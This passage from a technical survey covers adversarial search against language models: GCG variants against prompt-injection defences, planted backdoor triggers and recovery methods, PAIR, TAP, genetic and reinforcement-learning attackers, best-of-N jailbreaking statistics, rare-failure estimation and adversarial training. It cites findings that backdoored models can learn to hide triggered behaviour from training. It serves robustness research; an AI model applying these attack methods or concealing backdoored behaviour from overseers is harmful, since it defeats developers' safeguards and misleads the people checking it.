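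The method assumes access to the checkpoints and the full prompt, which a developer has and an outsider normally lacks. For an open model, however, an attacker may be able to approximate the checkpoints by blending the weights of the undefended and defended versions. With 51 such blends, the attack succeeded in 18 of 20 cases against SecAlign on Llama-3-8B. A single suffix optimised for many prompts on that model also worked 63.9% of the time, without further optimisation, on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a separately released model with a related defence. A suffix from plain GCG never worked on it, and suffixes from the Mistral and Qwen models didn't transfer.

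A small training experiment suggests that search quality matters for adversarial training too. Yang and colleagues trained the SecAlign version of Llama-3-8B further on 30 examples with Checkpoint-GCG suffixes, then attacked it again on 20 other cases. Checkpoint-GCG's success rate fell from 100% to 50%. Training with plain GCG suffixes reduced it only to 85%, probably because most of those suffixes had never worked. Training and testing used the same injected instruction, so the experiment doesn't show whether the protection extends to other attacks.

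### Planted triggers and accidental ones

An experimenter can also create a known successful input by training a trigger into a model. The organisers of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge planted 1,000 triggers in each of two models, ten for each of 100 malicious outputs. Participants received all the outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80. The organisers scored each entry on how well its prompts produced the outputs and on recall, which measured how closely the prompts resembled the planted triggers.

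Straznickas and colleagues produced every output on their own system, but no team identified the planted triggers. The best recall was about 0.17. Random sentences similar to the known triggers scored between 0.14 and 0.17 because they shared a few words with the planted triggers by chance.

A better optimiser would probably not have fixed the low recall. When Straznickas and colleagues started GCG from the planted triggers in the smaller model, it stayed there only about a third of the time. In the other cases, it found a nearby prompt that made the malicious output even more probable. A perfect search for the lowest loss would therefore miss most of the planted triggers. The low recall was mainly an objective error, because the loss depended only on how probable a prompt made the malicious output, not on whether the prompt was the planted trigger.

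An accidental trigger is as useful to an attacker as the planted one, but the difference can matter for adversarial training. Suppose a model misbehaves on its planted trigger and on 50 accidental ones. If the search finds only the accidental ones, training may remove those and leave the planted one intact, and later searches will find nothing. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) found that planted behaviour could survive adversarial training, which in some cases taught models to recognise their triggers better and hide the behaviour.

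Planted triggers and optimised suffixes may also work through different mechanisms. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) compares their effects on hidden activations for 16 requests where both led to nearly the same reply. Two separately planted triggers had more similar effects than a planted trigger and a GCG suffix. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to doubt that training against GCG suffixes would remove a planted trigger.

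### Recent work on recovering triggers

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with planted triggers. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model. GCG and other gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger and found general jailbreaks instead.

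A simpler method did better. It tested about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger on the same prompts, then ranked them by success rate. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list, so this tests only whether a defender could recognise it after finding it. A defender could find a one-token trigger such as "pls" by trying the whole vocabulary, but could not find a phrase of several tokens this way.

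An accompanying post, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, reports more success with a score based on the curvature of the model's loss. The score estimates how much each token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal. Combined with a direct measure of refusal, it recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for two versions of GCG.

Other methods look for traces that planting a trigger leaves behind. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that prompts a model with special tokens from its chat format, which can make the model repeat fragments of the data used to plant the trigger. The scanner extracts suspicious phrases from those fragments and ranks them by their effects on the model's attention and output. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the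 behaviour. Microsoft reports a low rate of false alarms.

The scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed reply. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models whose trigger led to insecure code, which varies from one reply to the next. The method also depends on the model having memorised the right data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests that assumption on a model whose trigger is an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the trigger, and that text would not have activated it.

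*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that identifies one of a backdoor trigger's tokens from the model's weights alone. An attacker who knows about the method can defeat it by not poisoning the layers it scans and adding noise to them instead. Against this attack, the method recovered none of 16 triggers, and the backdoors still worked every time.

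Recovery is harder still when the searcher doesn't know what behaviour to look for. In 2026 the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find the triggers in three very large models and a smaller warm-up model. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by tushard, reports that about 15 people found the warm-up trigger and three people fully solved one of the large models, but nobody fully solved the other two. The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but any mention of "pi" often set off the behaviour too, which made the trigger easier to find than Jane Street had intended.

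### Whether these cases resemble natural failures

Brute-forced cases are easier than some natural failures because they include only targets that random sampling can reach. A failure that occurs on one prompt in a trillion would almost never enter the test. Brute-forced cases are harder in another way, because the attack must use only a few input tokens to make the model produce an exact output. A jailbreak can be much longer, and many different replies count as harmful, so there may be far more solutions to find.

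Planted triggers can also be easier or harder to find than natural failures. In ToxScreen, the poisoned examples made up between 1% and 10% of the training data, enough to leave traces that a natural failure might lack. The 2023 competitors also knew the malicious outputs and had the original, clean models. But the competition's organisers made their triggers harder to find by training against standard searches, and the cryptographic backdoors show how hard to find a trigger can be in principle. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, which describes a contest on image models, calls planted triggers a basic sanity check for tools meant to find unknown faults, since many real faults will not resemble planted ones.

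The cases from Checkpoint-GCG are closer to what a developer faces, because nobody planted the failures and the tests use defences that developers publish. However, the cases include only failures that some search has found. Even among those, plain GCG given an equal number of steps missed most of the working suffixes on all three SecAlign models.

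## Measurements of search by language models, evolution and repeated sampling

GCG and similar attacks change only a few tokens of the prompt. Other attacks search over whole texts, using language models, evolution or random variation to produce candidates. Nasr and colleagues describe these attacks as a loop that proposes candidates, scores the target model's replies, selects the best candidates and updates how it proposes new ones. They recommend searching text directly because they think gradient attacks on language models are still unreliable.

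### PAIR and TAP

PAIR, a method from 2023, uses one language model to attack another. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, adapted it to prompt injection to generate training data. Each round works as follows:

1. An attacking model proposes eight versions of an injected instruction.
2. The target model carries out the user's request with each version in its input.
3. A judging model scores each reply from 1 to 10 for how far it followed the injection, explains the score and suggests improvements.
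4. The algorithm keeps the best version, and the attacking model reads the recent attempts and the judge's comments before proposing the next eight.

Thirty rounds give 240 attempts. The search can make progress before any attempt succeeds, because a reply that partly follows the injection scores higher than one that ignores it. The comments can also suggest large changes of approach, whereas a token gradient only ranks swaps of single tokens.

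PAIR mostly refines one idea at a time, so it can use all its queries on a bad one. TAP, also from 2023, explores several ideas at once, as branches of a tree. Suppose it keeps 10 prompts and writes four revisions of each. A judging model might discard 12 of the 40 revisions for straying from the attacker's goal. The target then answers the other 28, and the best 10 go on to the next round. Pruning saves queries, but it can also remove a weak prompt whose later revisions would have worked.

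### Genetic search and archives

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of prompts and makes new ones by mutation, which alters one prompt, and crossover, which joins parts of two. AutoDAN, a 2023 attack, starts from jailbreaks that people wrote, swaps sentences between them and has a language model reword them. It scores each prompt by the probability that the target model begins its reply with a fixed phrase, so it needs access to the target's probabilities. Its objective has the same error as GCG's.

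Crossover can change several tokens at once, so it can reach suffixes that single-token swaps miss. In the earlier example with three positions, GCG started at AAA and never reached BBB, the suffix with the lowest loss. Crossover can produce BBB in one step by joining the first two tokens of BBA to the last token of AAB. But both parents have a higher loss than AAA, so a search that kept only the best members of its population would soon discard them.

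Separate populations, called islands, reduce this problem by evolving independently and only occasionally exchanging members. A MAP-Elites archive also helps, by sorting prompts into cells according to their features and keeping the best prompt in each cell. If the prompts in the example were sorted by their number of Bs, the archive would keep one prompt with a single B and one with two, however poor their losses.

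Rainbow Teaming (2024) builds an archive of prompts in which each cell combines a type of harm with a style of attack. It produces a varied collection of prompts instead of only the single most effective one, which could help a developer whose training data covers too few kinds of attack. The variety is limited to the features the developer chose, and an empty cell doesn't prove that the model resists that kind of attack.

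### Attackers that learn by reinforcement

PAIR, TAP and genetic search start from scratch for each case. PISmith instead uses reinforcement learning to train the attacking model to get better at attacking a particular target. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* and *Learning to Inject* also use reinforcement learning for prompt injection.

For their PISmith tests, Chen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model as the attacker on 100 cases. The attacker wrote 15 injections per case on each pass, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Over ten passes, it wrote about 15,000 injections. The researchers then froze the attacker and used it to generate 10 injections for each of 1,024 new cases.

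This kind of training is hard to start against a strong defence. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, no attempt in a group of 15 failures scores above the group's average, so the attacker learns nothing from that group. When each injection has a 0.001 chance of success, 98.5% of groups contain only failures. Partial credit or an easier first target would help. Rewarding only success also doesn't encourage the attacker to vary its approach once it has found one that works.

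A developer who uses such an attacker in adversarial training has to keep retraining it as the defended model changes. Chen and colleagues considered this almost infeasible for all but the largest companies. OpenAI trained attackers and defenders together for GPT-Red.

### Access, cost and success rates

The table gives success rates from *SecPO* on SEP, a benchmark of injected instructions. The first row is the share of cases in which at least one of six fixed templates works. The two defended models received the same kind of training as Meta-SecAlign.

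| Attack | Attempts per case | Llama-3.1-8B, undefended | Llama-3.1-8B, defended | Qwen3.6-27B, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 6 | 98.1% | 1.8% | 2.9% |
| TAP | up to 800 | 100% | 84.6% | 90.1% |
| Genetic search with islands and an archive | up to 800 | 100% | 89.1% | 93.7% |
| PISmith | 10, after training | 98.7% | 95.1% | 94.0% |

Genetic search also succeeded far more often than a fixed attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Against the defended Qwen model, the fixed attack succeeded in 2.2% of cases, and genetic search succeeded in 78.8% of an 80-case subset.

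For the adaptive attacks on SEP, Chen and colleagues counted a success only if nine judgements from three language models all agreed. The benchmark's own test checks whether the reply contains a telltale word. The researchers checked 1,024 replies by hand and found that this test had wrongly counted 67 as successes, often because the word appeared inside a longer one.

PISmith's training adds about 15 attempts per case when spread over the 1,024 test cases. PISmith therefore needed far fewer queries to the target than the other two searches, but the researchers had to train a separate attacker for each model. A standard GCG run tests 256,000 suffixes per case, though most tests need only one pass through the model and no full reply. Chen and colleagues report that the fastest gradient attacks take about one GPU-minute per case. These figures exclude the compute used by the attacking and judging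 models, so they are not a comparison at equal compute.

The three searches need only the target's text replies, so they can be used against closed models. The prompts they find are also usually readable, which Chen and colleagues consider an important advantage because a filter for improbable text can catch most gradient suffixes. But Chen, Wei and colleagues, whose attacks on certified defences appeared earlier, got past such a filter by including it in the search.

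Text searches can also find different kinds of failure from those found by suffix searches such as GCG. Against a defence that repeats the user's request, Nasr and colleagues' genetic search produced an injection that presented the attacker's task as a step required before the user's task. A suffix search keeps the original request and adds a few tokens, so it cannot translate the request or spread it over several messages, and it is unlikely to produce a coherent pretext. A language model will rarely generate the meaningless strings that GCG finds.

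One text search can also miss injections that another finds. Chen and colleagues trained another version of Qwen3.6-27B on injections from PAIR. PISmith succeeded against it in 1.8% of cases and genetic search in 13.3%, so PISmith missed a working injection in at least 11.5% of cases. PISmith had only 10 attempts per case, which may explain some of the difference.

### No test for when to stop

GCG can test every single-token swap, but finding that none lowers the loss would show only that the prompt is a local minimum. A search that rewrites whole prompts cannot show even this, because the number of possible rewrites is practically unlimited. Such a search stops when it succeeds or reaches its budget limit. Its scores can also level off because the attacking model stops producing new kinds of prompts.

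Repeated failure gives a limited statistical guarantee when the attempts are independent draws from one fixed source. If 800 attempts all fail, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the success probability per attempt is below 0.37%. But at a probability of 0.37%, another 800 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. The guarantee also doesn't cover prompts that the source never produces, and it doesn't apply to PAIR or TAP, where each attempt depends on earlier ones.

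### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker can also ignore the feedback and keep trying. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability 0.001, the earlier formula for ASR@k gives a 21% chance of at least one success in 240 attempts, 55% in 800 and 95% in 3,000.

An average success rate is not enough for this calculation, because success rates vary between requests. Suppose one request in ten has a 1% chance of being broken per attempt and the others have no chance. The average is again 0.001, but 800 attempts break only about 10% of the requests.

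The attempts also have to differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the variation can come only from the way the attack rewrites the prompt or from randomness in the model or its defence. Without either, 800 attempts are one attempt repeated. The paper also gives an exact way to calculate success rates for smaller budgets from stored results. If k of M stored attempts succeeded, a random selection of N contains at least one success with probability

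1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. With 2 successes among 100 attempts, a random 10 include a success 19% of the time.

A judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, then 800 attempts on a model that never fails have a 55% chance of producing at least one false success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found a large effect of this kind in an experiment that repeatedly sent unchanged harmful requests. The measured success rate was 100% with a check for refusal phrases, 50% with a language model as judge, and 42% with an informal manual review.

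### Best-of-N jailbreaking

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tried up to 10,000 random variations of each of 159 harmful requests. They shuffled letters, changed capitals and altered characters while keeping each request readable, and they reviewed by hand every reply that their automatic judge flagged. At least one variation worked for 89% of requests on GPT-4o, 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single attempt with the unaltered request worked for 0.6% of requests on Sonnet and none on Gemini.

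On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 49% of requests with 100 attempts per request, for about $9, and on 89% with 10,000 attempts, for $866. The random changes mattered, since 500 varied attempts succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as 500 attempts with the original text. But when the researchers sent successful text prompts again, the prompts worked only 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model.

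Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate approximately followed a power law:

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

where N is the number of attempts and a and b are constants fitted for each model. Every tenfold increase in N therefore multiplies −log(ASR) by the same factor. On GPT-4o, the success rate was 49.4% at 100 attempts and 74.4% at 1,000, so −log(ASR), using natural logarithms, fell from 0.706 to 0.296. Multiplying by the same factor again gives 0.124, which corresponds to a success rate of 88.3% at 10,000 attempts. The measured rate was 88.7%. This shows that the curve fits well, but it is not a forecast, because the researchers estimated the rates for smaller budgets by resampling the full run.

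Forecasts of the success rate at 10,000 attempts, made from only the first 1,000 attempts per request, were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. Forecasts of the rate at 7,200 attempts were off by an average of 6.3 points for images and 2.5 for audio. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that ended with the highest success rates, partly because the method treated every request that had not been broken in the first 1,000 attempts as impossible to break. Giving those requests a small chance of success instead cut the error for Sonnet from 3.3 points to 0.9, but the same correction overestimated Sonnet's success rate on images by 32 points.

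### Why the curve bends

A single request with a fixed success probability does not follow a power law, since its chance of surviving N attempts falls exponentially. The slower curve comes from averaging over easy and hard requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large budgets, the share of requests still unbroken is then approximately

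unbroken after N = unbroken after n · (n/N)^α

A smaller α means that more requests have success probabilities close to zero. If all of the first 100 attempts fail for 40% of requests and α is 0.4, all of the first 1,000 should fail for about 16%. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points (1.25 according to their introduction), compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse than the ADV-LLM attack on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth.

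*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. Biroli measured how steeply the share of requests still unbroken fell as attempts increased, using models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. A power law has a constant exponent, but the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000. His statistical model assumes that the logarithm of the success probability is roughly normally distributed across requests. If he is right, a power law fitted to few attempts will underestimate the success rate at many, as some of Hughes and colleagues' forecasts did.

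Biroli fitted his model to 100 variations of each request and predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000. His predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 2 for Feng and colleagues' method. But his fit used 300 replies to each variation, or 30,000 per request, which is more than the attack he was predicting would use. The results therefore support the shape of his curve but don't show that a developer could save any effort. Most of his experiments added noise to embeddings instead of changing text. When people reviewed replies from one model, they found that only 14% of those his main judge had labelled harmful were harmful, although the predictions remained accurate with stricter judges.

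He also shows why the far end of any such curve is hard to interpret. After enough attempts, only the hardest request in the test set remains unbroken, and from then on the curve describes that one request.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Best-of-N forecasts concern a fixed list of requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead predict how dangerous the worst query will be among many that nobody has sent yet. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model produces a particular harmful reply. This probability can be calculated from the model's token probabilities, even if the query has only ever led to refusals.

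The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The researchers convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. They fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, then extend the line to rarer queries. On this line, −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the most dangerous query in 100 has p = 10⁻⁸ and the most dangerous in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁶, then −log₁₀ p has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. The forecast for the most dangerous query in 10,000 is therefore p = 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 3 in 100,000.

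Jones and colleagues tested this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two Claude models and their base versions, they used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the remaining forecasts must have missed by much more. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

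These tests measured the probability of one exact reply, which misses other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled replies and looked for a key term for each substance. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, but this test covered only substances whose highest probability among 100 queries was below 0.5.

They also forecast the chance that at least one of n queries produces the harmful reply when each is sent once:

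1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This can be high even when each p is small. With 1,000 test queries, this forecast was off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude for deployments of up to 500,000 queries.

### Estimating probabilities below one in 100,000

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied failures too rare to appear in a random sample of practical size. They used models with one, two and four layers and eight sources of random input, such as English words or fragments of Python code. They tested methods for estimating how often a model would rank a given token as the most likely next token. They first ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true probabilities, and chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method then estimated these probabilities using about 65,000 inputs.

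Two of the methods, ITGIS and MHIS, use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the failure more common and then corrects for the change. For example, if the altered distribution makes failing inputs 100,000 times more common and 100 of 1,000 samples fail, the estimated failure rate under the original distribution is 100/1,000 divided by 100,000, or one in a million. ITGIS uses gradients to adjust the probability of each input token separately. MHIS takes a random walk through complete inputs, with steps modelled on GCG.

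The other two methods extrapolate from internal activations without searching for a failing input. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) splits each activation into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It combines every first part with every second part, so 65,000 samples give more than 4 billion artificial activations. The simplest method fits a normal curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

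Wu and Hilton report squared errors in the logarithm of the probability. The table converts the averages of these errors into factors, so 5 means an estimate was typically too high or too low by a factor of five.

| Method | One layer | Four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 12.7 | 14.0 |
| Normal curve | 11.1 | 12.4 |
| QLD | 7.1 | 9.3 |
| ITGIS | 4.4 | 7.5 |
| MHIS | 6.1 | 5.3 |

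Importance sampling did best, but these figures make all the methods look better than they would be in practice. The researchers rescaled the estimates using the true probabilities of other tokens, partly because many raw estimates were zero. A developer would not have those probabilities.

Importance sampling also faces the difficulty of adversarial search, because it fails if it never finds a failing input. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) report that this often happened with the rarest tokens. Their alternative method searches the model's final activations in stages. If each stage keeps the tenth of the samples closest to the failure and generates new ones around them, six stages reach an event with a probability of one in a million. This method had a smaller average bias than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models. But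 QLD tends to overestimate, so it scored better when they penalised underestimates heavily, as a developer worried about catastrophic failures might. Both methods generate activations that real inputs may never produce, much as embedding attacks use vectors that match no text.

Estimation without search could work even where search is infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a scrambled code of fixed length. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit code, but treating the codes as random gives a good estimate of that code's probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶. A developer could train a model to reduce such an estimate. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training on the failing inputs, whereas QLD would provide a training signal without any failing input.

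### Rare failures and worst cases

A failure that is extremely rare under random sampling can still be easy for an attacker to cause. Suppose a model fails only when its input is one particular sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. A random five-token input triggers the failure about 3 times in 10²³, so an accurate forecast would be that it will practically never happen by chance. An attacker who finds the sequence can cause the failure every time. Unlike the probability of failure, the worst-case loss does not depend on how often each input occurs.

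In Hughes and colleagues' results, the number of attempts needed depended heavily on the source of the prompts. When they preceded each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a long series of examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, the number of attempts needed for a 74% success rate fell from 6,000 to fewer than 300. A forecast based on random spelling changes alone would have badly underestimated this attack. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same source, and they did not test attackers who adapt to the model.

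Optimisation, by contrast, can find failures too rare ever to occur in ordinary use and can miss common ones by searching the wrong kind of input, as Jones and colleagues point out. Forecasting is therefore better suited to studying accidents across billions of ordinary queries, and optimisation to studying deliberate attacks.

Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of failure over a distribution that gives every possible input a nonzero probability. Any estimate above zero would then show that a failing input exists. For the five-token trigger, though, the estimator would have to distinguish 3 × 10⁻²³ from zero, and the smallest probabilities in their tests were around 10⁻⁹.

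## Training experiments with token, embedding and hidden-state attacks

A search that misses the worst-case input can still be useful in adversarial training if learning to resist the inputs it finds helps the model resist others. Researchers test this by training a model against one kind of attack and then attacking it with text.

### People as the adversary

In an early experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, people did most of the searching for worst-case inputs. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to filter a story generator's output in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. The classifier was given three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, and had to reject the fourth if it introduced an injury to any character.

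The researchers attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each. Contractors first wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier scored as safe. GPT-3 then paraphrased these, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the tokens with the largest gradients and listed replacements, ranked by how far each lowered the classifier's score. This resembles later gradient-guided token searches, except that a person chose the replacements and kept the text readable.

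Training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The failures they found also became less blatant. Passages that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, so they were mostly old failures that training had not removed.

The search still missed serious failures. When the researchers used the tool, they found more blatant injuries than the contractors had, because they tried different strategies. They also tried and failed to train a language model as the adversary. Ordinary testing could not detect the improvement from adversarial training. On about 100,000 new passages, each version of the classifier, with or without it, missed two or three of 2,447 injuries.

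### Stored suffixes in R2D2

Automatic attacks on chatbots were at first too slow to run during training. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that GCG took about 20 minutes to optimise one suffix for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100 GPU. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, avoided this delay by training on a fixed set of harmful prompts. *HarmBench* describes the results as negative. Training on a fixed set doesn't involve searching for new worst-case prompts as the model changes, so the model can learn to refuse the prompts in the set and remain vulnerable to others.

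Mazeika and colleagues kept the search running but spread its cost over the whole of training. Their method, R2D2, stores 180 prompts, each paired with the opening of a harmful reply. Each update of the model works as follows:

1. The algorithm picks eight of the stored prompts at random.
2. It runs five GCG steps on each, against the current model, and stores the improved versions.
3. It trains the model on these eight prompts and on ordinary conversations.

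The method resets a fifth of the stored prompts every 50 updates to keep them varied. Starting from old suffixes saves work, as in Checkpoint-GCG, but the search is still short. A run of 500 updates includes 20,000 GCG steps, which are spread over about 500 suffixes because of the resets. Each suffix gets an average of about 40 steps, compared with 500 in a standard GCG run.

On the eight prompts, the loss includes a "toward" term that rewards a fixed refusal and an "away" term, −log(1 − P), that penalises a high probability P of the harmful opening.

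Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to Mistral-7B and compared the result with Zephyr-7B, a chatbot built from the same base model. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the R2D2 model, compared with 30.2% for Llama-2-13B, the next most resistant model they tested. Every attack succeeded less often on the R2D2 model than on Zephyr, but the improvement was smaller for PAIR, TAP and an attack that generates new prompts from earlier examples. These three attacks differ most from GCG, and the researchers suggested that training might need to include several kinds of attack.

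This model appeared more resistant to GCG than it was, because GCG missed some suffixes that work. The combination of ADC and GCG described earlier found working suffixes for about a quarter of requests.

*Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* later re-ran R2D2 and tested checkpoints throughout training. It reports that a fixed set of attacks stopped working at early checkpoints. But those checkpoints also had the highest rate of refusing safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, and they failed a test of ordinary usefulness. A model that refuses everything would resist any attack, so the early result is weak evidence of how good the search was. As the model became more useful again, GCG run against each checkpoint succeeded 41.5% of the time at step 250 and 61.3% at step 500.

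### Embedding attacks in CAT and CAPO

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced GCG with an embedding attack in two methods, CAT and CAPO. The attacker adds a shift δ to each token's embedding in a harmful request and improves it in ten steps:

δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ log P(harmful reply given x + δ))

The sign function keeps only whether each entry in the gradient is positive or negative. If the gradient is (0.3, −0.02) and the step size α is 0.001, the shift changes by (0.001, −0.001). Each token's shift is at most ε long, and the researchers set ε as a fraction of the average length of the model's token embeddings. They used 0.05 for Mistral and Llama-2 and 0.075 for Zephyr. For CAT on the two smallest models, Gemma and Phi-3, the paper gives 0.1 in the main text and 0.3 in an appendix.

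CAT then trains the model on the shifted request with a toward term, −log P(safe reply), and an away term, log P(harmful reply), plus a term for ordinary conversations. Unlike R2D2's away term, CAT's has no lower limit, so it keeps strongly favoring further reductions after the harmful reply has become rare. If training reduces the probability of the harmful reply from 1% to 0.01%, R2D2's term falls only from 0.01 to 0.0001, while CAT's falls from −4.6 to −9.2. The researchers found that CAT's away term could dominate training and make the model refuse harmless requests, so they set a cut-off below which further reductions have almost no effect. When they tried R2D2's version instead, they couldn't find a model that was both robust and useful.

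CAPO adapts a method for training on preferences between pairs of replies. It measures how far the model has moved towards the safe reply:

h = log [P(safe given x + δ) / P₀(safe given x)] − log [P(harmful given x + δ) / P₀(harmful given x)]

Here P₀ is the probability under the original model, without an attack. The loss is (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25, it is lowest at h = 2, where the ratio of the safe reply's probability to the harmful one's is e² (about 7.4) times its original value. Increasing h further raises the loss again, which keeps the model close to its original behaviour. CAPO therefore doesn't need ordinary conversations in its training data.

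### How much compute the embedding attack saves

The table gives Xhonneux and colleagues' estimates of the cost of each method. A pass is one run through the model, forward or backward.

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes to attack one example | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Harmful examples per update | 32 | 8 | 64 |
| Updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Total passes in training | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
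| Seconds per update on one A100 | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The saving that the paper advertises, 299-fold, compares R2D2's total with CAPO's. Compared with CAT's total, the saving is 708-fold.

Both figures depend on R2D2's settings, which Xhonneux and colleagues took from its published code. Mazeika and colleagues instead report 500 updates with eight harmful examples each. With those settings, the GCG search takes about 10.3 million passes, 19 times CAPO's total and 44 times CAT's. The reported training time also suggests fewer than 2,000 updates. R2D2 took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours, whereas 2,000 updates at the speed in the table would take about 870 GPU-hours.

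The saving is still large when measured in GPU time. At 3.2 seconds per update, CAT's 780 updates take about 42 minutes on one GPU, less than a hundredth of R2D2's 128 GPU-hours. CAT also trained only small add-on matrices and stored the model's weights at low precision, which may explain part of the difference.

### Results on 40 requests

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and attacked each with 40 harmful requests from HarmBench. They also sent 40 harmless requests phrased in the same style and counted how many each model answered. The table shows three of the models. Its figures for Gemma with CAPO come from a table in the paper's appendix, but a chart in the main text shows zero for both AutoDAN and PAIR.

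| Model | GCG success | AutoDAN success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini, original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
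| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 20% | 0% | 7.5% | 64% |

Training on small shifts in embeddings clearly reduced the success of GCG, even though GCG adds real tokens that fall outside those shifts. The effect on PAIR was much less reliable. CAT made no difference to PAIR on Phi-3, and on Mistral PAIR still succeeded on 31 of the 40 requests, down from 36. PAIR rewrites the whole request, so its prompts may fall far outside the range of shifts used in training. AutoDAN also changes far more than a suffix, but CAT stopped it on Mistral, possibly because AutoDAN and the training attack both try to make a fixed opening likely.

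CAPO resisted PAIR much better than CAT on Phi-3 and Mistral, but the Mistral model also refused more than a third of the harmless requests. Testing an attack on 40 requests gives only weak evidence of robustness, because even if it fails on all of them, its true success rate could be as high as 7% at 95% confidence.

The paper reports conflicting success rates for PAIR. For Zephyr after CAT, the rate is 10% in the text and zero in a chart. For the R2D2 model, it is 40% in the text and 60% in a table and a chart. On any combination of these figures, PAIR succeeded more often against R2D2 than against the CAT model, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

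A control experiment shows that the embedding attack mattered. Training with CAPO's loss but without shifting the embeddings lowered GCG's success rate by 2.5 points on Gemma and raised it by 2.5 points on Phi-3, a change of one request in each case.

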